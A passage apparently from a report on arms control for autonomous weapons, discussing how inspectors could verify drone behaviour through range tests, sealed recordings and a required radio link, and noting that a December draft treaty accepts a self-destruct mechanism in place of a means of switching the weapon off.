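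Inspectors could instead take an unarmed drone to a test range with dummy people and vehicles, cut its radio link, and record what it approached. This would show how the installed software behaved without revealing the code. Altmann's proposal for sealed recordings, described earlier in connection with Libya, would also keep the code secret and would cover actual attacks.

Hardware rules would be easier to check. If a treaty required every weapon that can select people to carry a working radio link, investigators could look for one in the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. The absence of a link would itself be a violation, although finding one would not prove that anyone had used it. The December draft would not create such a rule, because it accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of a means of switching the weapon off.
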